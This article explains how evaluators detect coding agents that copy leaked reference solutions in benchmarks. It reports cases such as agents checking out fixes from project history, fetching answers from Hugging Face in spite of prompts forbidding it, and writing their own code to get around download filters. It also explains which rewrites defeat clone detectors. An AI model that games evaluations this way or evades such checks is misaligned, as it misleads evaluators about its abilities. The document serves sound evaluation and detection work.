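# Detecting Copied Reference Solutions in Evaluations of Coding Agents

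## What is a leaked solution, and what would show that an agent used one?

A coding agent is an AI model that works on a programming task over many steps, running commands, reading files and editing code. Companies and researchers compare agents on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with automatic grading. Many of the best-known benchmarks reuse problems that programmers have already solved in public. The known correct answer to a task is its reference solution. If the agent can open a copy of that answer during the test, the solution has leaked, and the agent may earn full marks without doing the work the task is meant to measure.

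*Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (Shao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a clear example. The task was to add support to OpenLibrary, an open online catalogue of books, for importing data from ISBNdb, a book database. The agent, which ran on Claude Opus 4.8, cloned the public OpenLibrary project, searched its history for the change that had added the ISBNdb import, inspected it, and checked out the finished files instead of working out the solution itself. The patch it submitted changed exactly those files, and the grader gave it credit. The search cannot have been hard, since the task's identifier contained the code number of the change on which the benchmark's makers had based the task.

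Few cases will be this easy to judge. If the agent had read the finished files and then written the feature with different names and a different structure, it would have received the same grade, and anyone who looked only at the submitted code might have noticed nothing odd.

### How a repository-based benchmark works

A repository contains a software project's code and the record of every change to it. Each saved change is a commit. On GitHub, the largest host of public repositories, users report bugs and request features as "issues", and programmers propose changes as "pull requests", which the project's maintainers merge if they approve.

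Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) built the *SWE-bench* benchmark from this record. They collected about 90,000 pull requests from 12 popular Python projects and kept those that were merged, resolved an issue and changed the project's tests. Then they ran those tests before and after each fix and kept only the candidates in which at least one test went from failing to passing, which left 2,294 tasks.

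The agent receives a description of the problem and the project as it stood before the fix. *Choosing Coding-Agent Benchmarks for Practice* (Shayanfar, Gallaba and Hassan, 2026) calls this version the base commit. The agent submits a patch, which is a list of lines to add and remove. The evaluators withhold the reference solution, or gold patch, and a set of hidden tests. Some of these tests, the fail-to-pass tests, fail on the old code and should pass once the problem is fixed. The rest, the pass-to-pass tests, check that the patch has not broken what already worked. The task counts as resolved if all the hidden tests pass.

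*SWE-Bench Pro* (Deng, Da and colleagues, 2025), the source of the OpenLibrary task, follows the same plan with larger changes. It takes pairs of consecutive commits and uses the changes to test files as the hidden tests and all other changes as the gold patch. Its reference solutions average 107.4 lines across 4.1 files, compared with 32.8 lines across 1.7 files in SWE-bench. Claude Opus 5 resolves 99.4% of the 642 tasks in the revised edition, *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026).

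Many different patches can pass the hidden tests, which check only what the code does, and agents do submit different ones. Among the tasks that Claude Opus 4.6 resolved, Shayanfar and colleagues found patches larger than the gold patch on one benchmark and smaller on another. A copied patch and an original one get the same grade if both pass, so evidence of copying has to come from somewhere else.

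### Retrieval and training contamination

An agent can get the reference solution through retrieval or training contamination. Retrieval means the agent reads the solution, or something derived from it, during the test. Training contamination means the solution was in the model's training data, so the model may recall it without looking anything up.

Models have both recalled reference solutions from training and retrieved them during evaluations. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) tested three models for recall of SWE-bench Verified, a subset of 500 SWE-bench tasks screened by human experts. Given only a task's identifier, Gemini 3 Flash produced details of the gold patch, including line numbers. For some tasks, every model could reproduce either the gold patch or exact wording from the problem description. In *AuraForge*, Wang, Zhao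 and colleagues (2026) tested 26 combinations of model and agent software on coding tasks. The agents had access to the project history and the network, but the prompt forbade them to retrieve the reference implementation. A rule-based filter flagged suspicious runs, and a language model then judged whether the agent had found and used the reference implementation. By this measure, agents did so in 16% of 5,174 runs, and in up to 40% of the runs of one model.

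Evaluators have long tried to avoid contamination by using issues newer than a model's training cutoff, the date after which nothing new enters its training data. Jimenez and colleagues considered the ability to keep adding such issues a strength of their design. *SWE-bench-Live*, the benchmark described in *SWE-bench Goes Live!* (2025), continuously collects new issues for this reason.

Using tasks newer than the model prevents it from recalling their solutions from training. But CAISI, the US government's centre for evaluating AI, points out that an agent can still find a solution during the test. These tasks are built from fixes that a project has already merged, so a public project's fix is on the web before the agent takes the test, however recent the issue.

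Copyleft licences also don't stop an agent from looking up a fix during a task, because the code is still public. Deng and colleagues chose public projects under copyleft licences such as the GPL because they reasoned that these put legal obstacles in the way of commercial training. The licences may do that, but the OpenLibrary case still happened on this benchmark. Only the 276 tasks that Deng and colleagues took from start-ups' private code have no public fix to find.

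Even if evaluators delete every copy of a solution that an agent could access, the agent may still pass by reproducing the solution from the model's memory.

Reading public code counts as retrieval only when the code is an answer to the task. *SWE-Journey* (2026), a benchmark of long exchanges between a simulated user and a coding assistant, includes a case of each kind, both with the model GPT-5.6-Sol. One task called for a module for Ansible, a tool that automates the set-up of computers and network equipment. The model searched GitHub, found the pull request that had added such a module, and wrote the published file into its own working copy. In the other case, the model consulted the public code of Matplotlib, a plotting library, while building new controls for axis labels. That request had been generated for the benchmark, so the model was using related code as a guide, as programmers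 routinely do.

### Four types of clone

In the Ansible case, matching hashes proved that the agent's file was identical to the published one. A hash is a short fingerprint calculated from a file's contents, and even one extra space changes it. This test therefore misses copies with small edits, so evaluators also need a way to describe how similar two files are.

Researchers who study duplicated code speak of clones, and usually sort them into four types. Krinke and Ragkhitwetsagul (2025), in *How the Misuse of a Dataset Harmed Semantic Clone Detection*, take their definitions from a 2014 paper by Svajlenko and colleagues. A five-line Python function that removes the hyphens from a book number will serve as an example:

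```python
def clean_isbn(text):
    digits = ""
    for ch in text:
        if ch != "-": digits += ch
    return digits
```

A type 1 clone differs only in layout and comments.

```python
def clean_isbn(text):
    digits = ""              # characters kept so far
    for ch in text:
        if ch != "-":
            digits += ch
    return digits
```

A type 2 clone may also have different names and different literal values, such as a space where the original has a hyphen. Here only the names change:

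```python
def normalise(code):
    out = ""
    for c in code:
        if c != "-": out += c
    return out
```

In a type 3 clone, somebody has added, removed or altered whole statements. This version also trims blanks from the ends and skips hyphens by a different route:

```python
def normalise(code):
    out = ""
    for c in code.strip():
        if c == "-": continue
        out += c
    return out
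```

A type 4 clone does the same job with code that looks different.

```python
def normalise(code):
    return code.replace("-", "")
```

Any Python programmer might write that last version without having seen the original. In benchmark tasks generally, a correct solution written independently will often be a type 4 clone of the reference solution, because both do what the task requires. A type 4 match is therefore very weak evidence of copying, but it is the only kind of match left after a thorough rewrite.

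The boundary between types 3 and 4 is also less firm than the numbering suggests. Krinke and Ragkhitwetsagul compare older definitions and find that they conflict. Carter and colleagues (1993) define a type 3 clone as very similar code with small changes that fit it to a new function. Roy and colleagues (2009) define it as a copied fragment with further modifications, so applying their definition requires already knowing whether the code was copied, which is what an evaluator wants to find out. For type 4, Carter and colleagues require identical function, a property that is undecidable in general, and allow that the second programmer may not have known of the first version. Unlike Carter and colleagues, Roy and colleagues require that type 4 clones look different. The later definitions of type 3 also don't limit how many statements may change, so one study may classify a heavily edited copy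 as type 3 and another as type 4. A tool's published success rate on "type 3 clones" therefore means little unless the reader knows which definition was used.

### False positives and false negatives

Any method for spotting copies will make mistakes, whether a program compares the code or a person reads the logs. It can flag independent work as copied, which is a false positive, or fail to flag copied work, which is a false negative.

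Shao and colleagues report real counts for their own detector, a language model that reads selected parts of a run's record and judges whether the score came from a shortcut. They tested it on 53 runs that they had also labelled by hand. The runs came from Frontier Science, a benchmark of scientific research problems, where the usual shortcut is to find the source paper and copy its solution. The table leaves out three runs in which the model being tested answered from memory without using any tools, which counts as training contamination.

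| Label given by hand | Flagged by the detector | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Copied from the source | 29 (true positives) | 9 (false negatives) |
| Worked out independently | 2 (false positives) | 10 (true negatives) |

Precision and recall summarize such a table. Precision is the share of flagged runs that were copies, here 29 of 31, or 0.94. Recall is the share of copies that the detector flagged, here 29 of 38, or 0.76.

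Precision depends on how common copying is among the runs tested. In this sample, about three runs in four were copies, and the detector's precision was 0.94. Suppose the same detector were applied to 1,000 runs, of which only 50 were copies. At the same recall, it would catch about 38 of them. It flagged 2 of the 12 independent runs in the table, and at that rate it would also flag about 158 of the 950 independent runs. Precision would fall to about 0.19, meaning that about four in five flagged runs would not be copies. Twelve independent runs are far too few to estimate the false-positive rate reliably, and the true rate could be much higher or lower. A high precision figure is therefore easy to misread without knowing what share of the tested runs were copies and how many were independent.

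### Resemblance, exposure and dependence

"The agent copied the solution" can mean three things, each needing its own evidence: resemblance, exposure or dependence. Resemblance means that the agent's code is like the reference solution, and comparing the two is enough to show it. Exposure means that the agent saw the reference solution during the test. Evidence for that comes mainly from the activity log, the full record of the agent's commands, the output it saw and its messages. Dependence means that the agent would have failed without the solution. The natural way to test this is a sealed run, in which evaluators remove the project history and block or restrict the network so that the agent can't reach known copies.

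An agent's patch can resemble the reference solution even if the agent had no access to that solution during the evaluation. The model may remember the fix from training. The fix may also be so small that most competent programmers would write the same thing. Deng and colleagues count 161 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified that need a change of only one or two lines. The task description may also give the answer away. When Dan and colleagues reviewed SWE-Bench Pro, they found descriptions that went through the reference patch file by file. An agent that followed one of these faithfully would write a patch very similar to the reference without having seen it.

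An agent that reads the fix and then rewrites it has been exposed to the leaked solution, but its code doesn't resemble that solution. This case is the hardest to detect for any method that looks only at code.

Before exposure, an answer must be within the agent's reach. Shao and colleagues call this earlier step "expose" in their own chain, "Expose, Exploit, Mislead", and it applies whether or not the agent looks at the answer. In one task, which asked for a fast way to join two tables, the expected results were in a folder that the agent could have read, but it never opened them and wrote a genuine program. A reachable copy is a fault in the benchmark and does not prove that the agent used it.

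Agents can retrieve reference solutions much more often than they depend on them. Dan and colleagues report that a frontier model copied reference solutions word for word from GitHub on 351 tasks that it solved. With GitHub blocked, it still solved 237 of them, so on about two thirds of the tasks it had copied an answer that it could apparently have produced without GitHub. Jain, at the coding-tool company Cursor, found something similar in *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*. An auditing model read the logs of 731 runs by Claude Opus 4.8 on SWE-Bench Pro and judged that 63% of the successful ones had retrieved the fix. Sealing the environment cut the score from 87.1% to 73.0%, but it should have fallen to roughly 32% if all of those runs had depended on the fix.

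These comparisons are imprecise. Agents' results vary between runs, so a few of the 114 lost successes may have been due to bad luck. Some of the remaining successes may also rely on memory. Still, the discrepancy is much too large to ignore. *Success Is Not Self-Explanatory* (Luo and Peng, 2026) argues that a suspicious log is evidence that the agent encountered the answer, but does not by itself show that the agent succeeded because of it. The paper adds that blocking a source can change the rest of the agent's search, so even a sealed run differs from the original in more than one way.

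Shao and colleagues measure dependence as G = S_exploit − S_intended, where S_exploit is the agent's score on a task with the shortcut and S_intended is its score on the same task without it. A large G means that most of the score came from the shortcut, and a G near zero means that the agent did not need it. They could calculate G for only five cases because the rest lacked a sound comparison score. OpenLibrary is not one of the five, so although the submission contains the finished files and the log records every step, nobody knows whether Claude Opus 4.8 could have written the ISBNdb import by itself.

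The claim an evaluator needs to prove depends on the purpose. To disqualify a run for breaking a rule against looking up the answer, an evaluator has to show exposure, even if the agent could have solved the task alone. Exposure is the wrong measure for correcting a published score, because it can remove too much. In Jain's study, disallowing every run that touched a copy would have lowered Claude Opus 4.8's score by about 55 points, while the sealed environment lowered it by 14.

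## Where do copies of a solution survive, and can evaluators find them all?

To keep an agent away from the reference solution, evaluators have to remove or block every copy it could open. Even after they hide the official fix, the same code may remain in files left over from building the software, in a later release of the package, or in a stranger's repository. Wang and colleagues saw agents use four channels: the project history, local copies, the internet, and package managers, which are programs that download and install software. The table divides these channels more finely.

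| Where the copy is | How it gets there | Countermeasure |
|---|---|---|
| Project history | The merged fix is a later commit | Delete the history |
| Build output, caches and installed packages | Evaluators built the project from its fixed version | Delete these files and search the rest of the disk |
| Vendored copies (code bundled inside another project) | Another tool includes the repaired library | Remove the tool, if the tests can run without it |
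| Later package releases | Maintainers ship the fix to their users | Install what the task needs in advance, then block downloads |
| Forks (copied projects that may develop separately) and mirrors (duplicates hosted elsewhere) | Anyone can copy a public project | Cut off the network, or block every known copy |
| Republished benchmark data | Somebody uploads the tasks again with their answers | Cut off the network, or block the sites that host the data |

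### Copies inside the test environment

Each task usually runs in a container, an isolated environment that evaluators start from an image. The image is a stored file system with the project, its libraries and its tools. It normally includes the project's commit history, where the agent can find the solution if evaluators forget to delete commits made after the task's starting point. *Claw-SWE-Bench* (2026) describes this problem in SWE-bench-Multilingual, a set of 300 tasks in several programming languages. The code that built the images deleted these later commits only from Python projects. In the other projects, it removed the link to the online repository but left the local history intact. An agent could take a pull request number from the task description and use it to find the fix in that history.

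After a proper clean-up, none of the eight models scored higher than before. Claude Opus 4.7 fell by 8.0 percentage points, Kimi 2.6 by 5.0 and Qwen 3.6-flash by 2.0. A loss of 2.0 points is only six tasks and could be chance, but some of the eight scores should have risen if the clean-up had made no difference.

Wang and colleagues first tried hiding only the commits that contained the reference implementation, but agents kept exploiting the rest of the history. They create each task by removing an existing feature from a project, and the agent has to write it again. Because a feature usually grows over many commits by different developers, the older history contains many partial answers. The researchers now delete the whole history and deliver each project as a single commit.

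Even then, the fixed code may still be on the disk, because evaluators build the image from the fixed version of the project so that its dependencies install and its build steps succeed. They then roll back the working files and cut out the feature. The rollback doesn't touch anything the build put elsewhere: a build folder, the installed copy of the package, an archive in the installer's cache, compiled extensions or, in JavaScript projects, the bundled output. An agent that looks through the installed Python packages may therefore find a fixed copy of the project it is supposed to repair. Some agents in Wang and colleagues' audit found a copy in the Python environment of their own scaffold, the software that connects a model to its tools.

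Wang and colleagues delete whatever the build made from the project itself and keep whatever belongs to a dependency. This rule fails for pip, the standard installer for Python packages, because pip bundles its own copy of requests, a popular library for fetching web pages. If the task is to repair requests, the repaired code comes with pip. The only remedy is to remove pip, which is acceptable when the tests don't use it.

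Nobody can list in advance every place a copy might survive, so Wang and colleagues also search the whole image. For every file from which they cut code, they regenerate the fixed text and compare it with every file on the disk. After deleting the copies, they check that the task still works. The security tests must fail on the vulnerable version and pass on the fixed one, the ordinary tests must give their published results, and the test command must not have changed. They keep a deletion only if it meets all these conditions, and they drop the task if the fix is still readable at the end.

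This search is about as thorough as a search can be, since an image has a limited number of files and the evaluators know what the fixed text looks like. But it would miss copies that no longer contain that text, such as compiled code and compressed JavaScript, which do the same job as the fixed source. Evaluators have to find those by location.

Answers can also sit in files outside the project. CAISI runs agents on Cybench, a set of hacking challenges in which the answer is a secret string, and discovered that the agents had found one of these strings in a configuration file where somebody had accidentally included it. NIST, CAISI's parent agency, also cites an observation by the evaluation organisation METR that models sometimes gained access to the existing answer used to check their work.

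### Copies on the internet

Evaluators often leave the network open because agents need it to install packages. CAISI ran SWE-bench Verified this way. On two of 498 tasks, OpenAI's o3 read a newer version of the library it was fixing and used it to write a successful fix. It could get the newer code from GitHub, or by installing the latest release and reading its source files. Blocking only GitHub would not have prevented the second method.

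The low count of two tasks in 498 comes from logs dated 2025 or earlier, and later agents look things up far more. In *GameLogicBench* (2026), a benchmark of game programming, four of five configurations retrieved the original project's source code when the network was open. All four solved more of the repository tasks than in sealed runs.

Wang and colleagues block downloads by rejecting agent commands known to fetch code or packages. This filter is easier to get around than a disconnected network, because an agent can write a short program that opens its own connection. On Cybench, CAISI found agents using both the command line and Python to fetch published solutions.

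Evaluators who keep the network open and block individual addresses need a list of every place that has the fix, which could be very long for a popular library. *DéjàVu* (2017) covers 4.5 million GitHub projects in Java, C and C++, Python and JavaScript, excluding those GitHub labels as forks. Only 85 million of the projects' 428 million files were distinct, mainly because of vendored libraries. Only 6% of the JavaScript projects stored their downloaded packages next to their own code, but those packages accounted for almost 70% of the files.

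These counts are nine years old and don't show how many copies of any particular fix exist. A vendored copy contains a fix only if somebody updated it after the fix came out, and many people never update theirs.

Evaluators also need to search beyond well-known projects. In *Beyond Dependencies*, Jahanshahi, Reid and Mockus (2024) traced identical file versions across public repositories and found that at least half of the copied files originated in small and medium-sized projects. They regard their figures as a lower bound on copying because they counted only identical files.

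Republished benchmark data is a separate problem because it may contain the answers without any of the project's code. The best-documented case comes from general question answering. Han, Mankikar and colleagues (2025) tested three search agents made by Perplexity in *Search-Time Data Contamination*, using benchmarks that included Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 questions written by experts. For about 3.4% of these questions, each agent retrieved a copy of the question and its answer from Hugging Face, a site that hosts datasets and models. The rate was about 1% on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, and between 1.9% and 4.2% on GPQA, a set of hard science questions.

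Owners of a dataset on Hugging Face can restrict access to it, but anyone with access can upload the data again without the restriction. The agents found such uploads. In one run, the agent worked out its own answer, compared it with the uploaded one, and submitted the uploaded one.

When Han and colleagues blocked Hugging Face, accuracy on the affected questions fell by about 15%. CAISI cites their work as evidence that agents can find solutions on sites that host a benchmark. Whether an agent does so depends partly on its tools. Agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI almost never retrieved a Hugging Face page, and Han and colleagues suspect that several of the search tools couldn't read the site's dataset previews.

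Blocking one site may not be enough. In another experiment, Han and colleagues limited the search to pages from before each benchmark's release. Scores on Humanity's Last Exam and SimpleQA were lower than with an unrestricted search, so pages published after the release apparently helped. Some of these pages may have repeated the questions and answers, but others may have been ordinary sources that happened to be new. Perplexity's date filter is also unreliable for pages without dates. It is unknown how much of the difference came from leaked answers.

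### How to search millions of repositories

Comparing a reference solution with hundreds of millions of files one by one takes too long, so search tools reduce each file to a short fingerprint and look for matches in an index. How they make the fingerprint determines which copies they find.

The simplest fingerprint is a hash of the file's contents, which still matches if the copy is renamed. Any edit changes the hash, so an edited copy no longer matches, and small edits are common. Developers sometimes copy a file and add a few comments, for instance. *On the Nature of Code Cloning in Open-Source Java Projects* (2021) found that 31.5% of exact clone pairs from unconnected projects had different hashes.

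*DéjàVu* also uses a more tolerant fingerprint. It splits the code into tokens (names, keywords and values), ignoring comments, whitespace and punctuation, then counts how often each token occurs and hashes the counts. A reformatted file still matches, but a file with a renamed variable doesn't, because the new name is a different token.

To find copies with small edits, a tool has to measure how much two files overlap. *The Adverse Effects of Code Duplication in Machine Learning Models of Code* (2018) does this with tokens, after exact matching had missed a large number of near-duplicates in an earlier dataset. MinHash is a common way to make such comparisons fast. The tool cuts each file into short overlapping runs of tokens, say three at a time. If A and B are the sets of runs from two files, their similarity is

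J = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|,

the number of runs they share divided by the number of different runs in both together.

MinHash estimates J without comparing the sets directly. It applies a hash function to every run in a file and keeps the smallest value. Each distinct run in the two files is equally likely to have the smallest value overall, and the files' minimums match when that run is in both, which happens with probability J. The tool repeats this with, say, 200 hash functions, and the share of matching minimums estimates J with a standard error of at most about 0.035.

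The function `clean_isbn`, which removes hyphens from a book number, shows how renaming affects the score. Counting punctuation, it has 24 tokens and therefore 22 runs of three consecutive tokens. Reformatting the function or renaming the file leaves all 22 intact, and J stays at 1. Renaming only the loop variable `ch` changes 9 runs, so the two versions share 13 runs out of 31 and J falls to 0.42. After renaming the function and all its variables, they share 2 runs out of 42, and J is 0.05. In a file of several hundred lines, renaming one local variable would barely affect the score, but systematic renaming would sharply lower it regardless of the file's length.

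A search of a large index also has to limit which pairs of files it compares. A usual method is to split the 200 minimums into 20 groups of 10 and compare two files only if all 10 values match in at least one group. The probability of such a match is 1 − (1 − J¹⁰)²⁰, which is about 90% for a pair with J = 0.8 but only 0.3% for a pair with J = 0.42, so the search would almost certainly miss the version of `clean_isbn` with one renamed variable.

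A Bloom filter tests only whether a given item is in a very large collection. It is a long row of bits that all start at 0. To add an item, a program applies several hash functions to it and sets the bits at the resulting positions to 1. To look up an item, the program checks the same positions. If any bit is 0, the item is not in the collection. If all are 1, the item is probably there, though other items may have set those bits. With 10 bits per item and 7 hash functions, the filter reports about 0.8% of absent items as present. It never misses an exact copy of an added item, but it treats an edited copy as a different item.

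All these methods compare files or pieces of text, but comparing only whole files often misses copied methods. In the Java study, only 2.3% of the exact method-level clone pairs from unconnected projects came from files that were themselves exact clones. The other pairs came from files that differed elsewhere.

Evaluators can also look for related repositories. GitHub labels a repository as a fork if its owner created it with the site's fork function. Several full copies of the Linux kernel's history on GitHub lack this label because kernel developers mostly work outside the site and copy the project by other means.

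In *Forking Without Clicking*, Pietri, Rousseau and Zacchiroli (2020) compared GitHub's fork label with two other tests on 41.4 million GitHub repositories. The first test links repositories that share at least one commit. Git identifies each commit by a hash, and two projects practically never produce the same commit independently. The second links repositories that had exactly the same complete set of files at some point, even if their histories differ. GitHub's label gave 18.5 million forks, shared commits gave 20.1 million, and shared file sets gave 25.3 million, so relying on the label alone might miss between 1.6 and 6.8 million repositories. Neither test catches vendored copies, because they deliberately ignored shared subfolders so that a project wouldn't count as a fork of every library it includes.

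Shared commits can also link unrelated projects. In *A Complete Set of Related Git Repositories Identified via Community Detection Approaches*, Mockus, Spinellis and colleagues (2020) grouped 116 million repositories by shared commits. One group contained almost 14 million repositories, most of them unrelated. Some developers apparently back up many projects in a single repository, which links them all. An algorithm that looks for densely connected groups reduced the largest group to about 355,000. For an evaluator who wants to block copies, false links are less of a problem than missed copies, because blocking an unrelated repository seldom does harm and a single missed copy may give away the answer.

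| Method | Renamed file | Renamed variable | Reformatted file |
|---|---|---|---|
| File hash | Finds the copy | Misses it | Misses it |
| Hash of token counts | Finds it | Misses it | Finds it |
| MinHash on runs of tokens | Finds it | Finds it if most runs are unchanged | Finds it |
| Bloom filter | Depends on the fingerprint stored | Depends on the fingerprint stored | Depends on the fingerprint stored |
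| Shared commits | Finds it if the copy kept its history | Finds it if the copy kept its history | Finds it if the copy kept its history |

Shared commits are a good way to identify forks because they don't depend on the files' current contents. But they don't show whether a fork contains the fix, and a fork that predates the fix and was never updated is harmless.

### An audit of SWE-Bench Pro

*AgentSeal* is an open-source audit tool whose developers examined all 731 public tasks of SWE-Bench Pro without running any model. For 234 tasks (32%), they found text from the gold patch in public repositories other than the original one.

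The developers did not separate these copies by kind, which may include forks, mirrors, vendored code, course projects, files from other benchmarks and independent copies. The audit also lacked the fixes' merge dates, so it can't show which copies existed before a model's training cutoff. The developers therefore call the 234 tasks a list for further checking and warn against treating 32% as a contamination rate.

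The developers put more trust in two smaller numbers. They found that 12 tasks directly overlapped with the contents of an index built to resemble training data. A Bloom filter for The Stack v2, a large public collection of code, also marked 76 "source repositories" as probable members. These are probably tasks rather than repositories, since the public tasks come from only 11 repositories, and some may be false positives. The developers stress that none of these signals proves that a model memorised anything.

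Their ranking makes sense for training contamination, which they were studying, but it should be reversed for retrieval. An agent with network access can read a copy posted last week as easily as an old one, so the missing dates hardly matter. A repository's presence in a training collection doesn't give the agent access to the fix. The 234 tasks are the more useful warning here, although a short patch may match unrelated code by chance, and a search for the patch's text will miss reworked copies.

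The official projects are a bigger source of solutions than all the copies. By the audit's estimate, about 75.4% of the gold patches are still visible in the main version of the original project. For 148 tasks, the audit also found code from the hidden tests in the original pull request, where an agent could read what its patch must pass.

### What an incomplete list means for detection

Evaluators can search every file in an image, but they can't search the whole internet, where people add copies every day. If the agent has open network access, the evaluators' list of copies will be incomplete.

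This weakens both blocking and any detector that compares the agent's code with known solutions. Suppose a project's official fix is the `clean_isbn` function with its loop, and the maintainer of a fork has repaired the same fault with a one-line text replacement. An agent finds the fork and copies that line exactly. Its code is identical to the fork's but at most a type 4 clone of the official fix, and independent work often produces type 4 clones.

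Although a match on one line would prove nothing, an exact match with an obscure fork on a hundred-line fix would be strong evidence of copying. An evaluator who had only the official solution would miss it. A fork's fix can differ from the official one without anyone trying to hide anything, because maintainers adapt a fix to their own version of the project, rename things to suit their style, or solve the problem before the official project does.

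Adding every known fork to the comparison helps detect copying, but it also makes independent work more likely to resemble one of the versions by chance. The evaluator therefore has to require a closer match before calling a solution copied. If the agent could search the web, low similarity to every known version doesn't rule out copying, because the agent may have found one that the evaluator didn't.

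## How do code-matching tools decide that two programs are related?

Code-matching tools measure how close an agent's code is to the official fix and to any other versions the evaluators could find. They convert each program into a simpler form that leaves out details a copier could easily change, then measure how much the simplified forms have in common. An edit that affects only the discarded details can't change the score, but discarding more details also makes independently written programs look more alike.

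Most of the well-known tools come from university teaching, where lecturers use them to compare students' homework. The tools rank pairs of programs by similarity, and a person then inspects the most similar pairs. Sağlam and Schmid (2025) stress in *Evaluating Software Plagiarism Detection in the Age of AI* that deciding which of those pairs are plagiarism remains a human judgement.

### Text, tokens, trees and graphs

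The main families of tools differ in the form of the program they compare.

| Form compared | What the tool discards | Edits it ignores |
|---|---|---|
| Text | Layout and comments | Reformatting |
| Tokens | Layout, comments and usually names and values | Reformatting and usually renaming |
| Syntax tree | Layout, comments, redundant brackets and sometimes names | Reformatting, extra brackets and sometimes renaming |
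| Dependence graph | All of these, and the order of statements that don't affect each other | Harmless reordering as well |

Text-based tools treat code as a series of lines or strings. NiCad, an example cited in *Feature Slice Matching for Precise Bug Detection* (2025), first normalises the text and then looks for simple differences. This works well for copies with a few changed lines, but renaming a variable changes every line where it appears.

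Most token tools replace every name with the same placeholder before comparing programs. The fully renamed version of `clean_isbn`, which scored 0.05 in the MinHash example, is then identical to the original and scores 1. Token tools still depend on order, so an inserted or moved statement interrupts a match.

A syntax tree shows how the parts of a program nest: a function contains a loop, which contains an assignment, and so on. One way to compare two trees is to count the edits that turn one into the other. Ebrahim and Joy (2026), in *Can Code Evaluation Metrics Detect Code Plagiarism?*, give the formula for such a measure, called TSED:

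S = max(1 − Δ / max(n₁, n₂), 0)

Here n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of nodes in the two trees, and Δ is the smallest total weight of the insertions, deletions and relabellings of nodes that turn one tree into the other. If the trees have 50 and 46 nodes and the conversion takes at least 10 edits, with every edit weighted 1, the score is 0.8. Each further edit lowers the score a little, whereas in a token tool one edit can make a whole matching passage too short to count.

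A program dependence graph has a node for each statement. An edge connects two statements if one determines whether the other runs, or supplies a value that the other uses. Swapping `count = 0` with an unrelated call to `print` changes the order of the tokens and the shape of the syntax tree, but the graph stays the same. Inserting statements that nothing else depends on makes the graph larger but leaves the original graph intact inside it. *GPLAG* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2006) used these graphs to detect plagiarism because reordering and inserted code could defeat the tools of the time.

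Searching for one graph inside another can take a very long time, and *Detecting Essence Code Clones via Information Theoretic Analysis* (2025) lists this as an obstacle to using graph tools on large collections. Some programs are also hard to turn into graphs. RUBY, another measure that Ebrahim and Joy tested, compares dependence graphs when it can build them, syntax trees when it can't, and tokens if it can build neither.

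### Winnowing, the algorithm behind MOSS

MOSS is a plagiarism-detection service that has been running since 1997. It has to compare large batches of programs quickly, so it stores only a small selection of hashes from each. Schleimer, Wilkerson and Aiken, in *Winnowing*, describe how it selects them:

1. Remove whatever shouldn't count, such as spaces, and replace every variable name with the same letter.
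2. Hash every run of k consecutive symbols. Schleimer and colleagues use characters as the symbols, but the method works equally well with tokens.
3. Move a window along the list of hashes, w hashes at a time. In each window, select the smallest hash, or the rightmost one if there is a tie.
4. Save each selected hash once, with its position. These hashes are the program's fingerprints.

Their own example is a line from a pop song, "A do run run run, a do run run". Without spaces, punctuation and capitals, it becomes `adorunrunrunadorunrun`, which has 21 letters and therefore 17 runs of five. Suppose these runs have the following hashes:

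```
adoru 77   dorun 74   orunr 42   runru 17   unrun 98   nrunr 50
runru 17   unrun 98   nruna  8   runad 88   unado 67   nador 39
adoru 77   dorun 74   orunr 42   runru 17   unrun 98
```

With w = 4, the first window contains 77, 74, 42 and 17, so the algorithm selects the smallest, 17. The next two windows contain the same 17 and nothing smaller, so they add no fingerprint. The fourth window is 17, 98, 50, 17. The two 17s tie, so the algorithm selects the rightmost as a new fingerprint. By the end of the sequence, it has selected 17, 17, 8, 39 and 17, which makes five fingerprints from 17 hashes.

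Winnowing guarantees that two texts will share a fingerprint if they share any run of at least w + k − 1 symbols, which is 4 + 5 − 1 = 8 letters in the example. The line begins and ends with the nine-letter run `adorunrun`, and both copies do produce the fingerprint 17 at the same point.

The guarantee holds because a shared run of w + k − 1 symbols contains w overlapping runs of length k, enough to fill one window. That window holds the same hashes in both texts, and the algorithm selects a hash using only the window's contents, so it selects the same one in both. It may miss a shorter shared run, and it can't detect one with fewer than k symbols.

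Simpler ways of selecting hashes offer no such guarantee. If a tool kept every tenth hash, adding one character at the start of a file would shift every position, and the copy might share no fingerprints with the original. Keeping every hash divisible by some number p works after an insertion, but it can leave long stretches without a fingerprint. When Schleimer and colleagues tried this on 500,000 web pages with p = 50, one stretch of more than 29,900 characters had none. Winnowing keeps about 2/(w + 1) of the hashes on random data, or roughly 2% when w is 100, and never leaves a gap longer than the window.

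MOSS looks up each program's fingerprints in an index and reports the pairs that share the most. Lecturers can submit the code they gave the whole class, and MOSS ignores any match with that code.

Schleimer and colleagues write that MOSS users have never reported a false positive, by which they mean a hash collision, where two different pieces of text have the same hash. If two students independently write the same twenty lines, MOSS correctly reports a shared passage, but an evaluator looking for copying would count that as a false positive.

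### JPlag and Dolos

JPlag, another widely used tool, compares complete token sequences. Its tokens describe in broad terms what the code does. *Finding Plagiarisms among a Set of Programs with JPlag* (Prechelt, Malpohl and Philippsen) shows a ten-line Java program that counts the characters in its input. JPlag reduces it to 12 tokens: begin class, variable definition, begin method, variable definition, assignment, call, begin while, assignment, end while, call, end method, end class.

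Renaming alone doesn't hide copying from JPlag, because names are left out of the token sequence it compares. Prechelt and colleagues asked volunteers to disguise copied programs. In 44 cases they renamed variables, methods or classes, which changed no tokens. *Detecting Essence Code Clones via Information Theoretic Analysis* describes token tools as weak against renaming, which is true of tools that keep names as tokens but not of JPlag or MOSS.

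To compare two sequences, JPlag uses an algorithm called greedy string tiling. It finds the longest run of tokens that occurs in both programs and marks it as a tile, so that no later match can use the same tokens. Then it looks for the next longest run among the unmarked tokens, and continues until no run is as long as the minimum match length M, which is 9 by default. The similarity score is

sim(A, B) = 2 × (tokens in tiles) / (|A| + |B|),

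where |A| and |B| are the lengths of the two sequences. If programs of 100 and 140 tokens have tiles that add up to 90 tokens, the score is 180/240, or 75%. Tiles can appear in a different order in each program, so moving a whole function to another place hardly affects the score.

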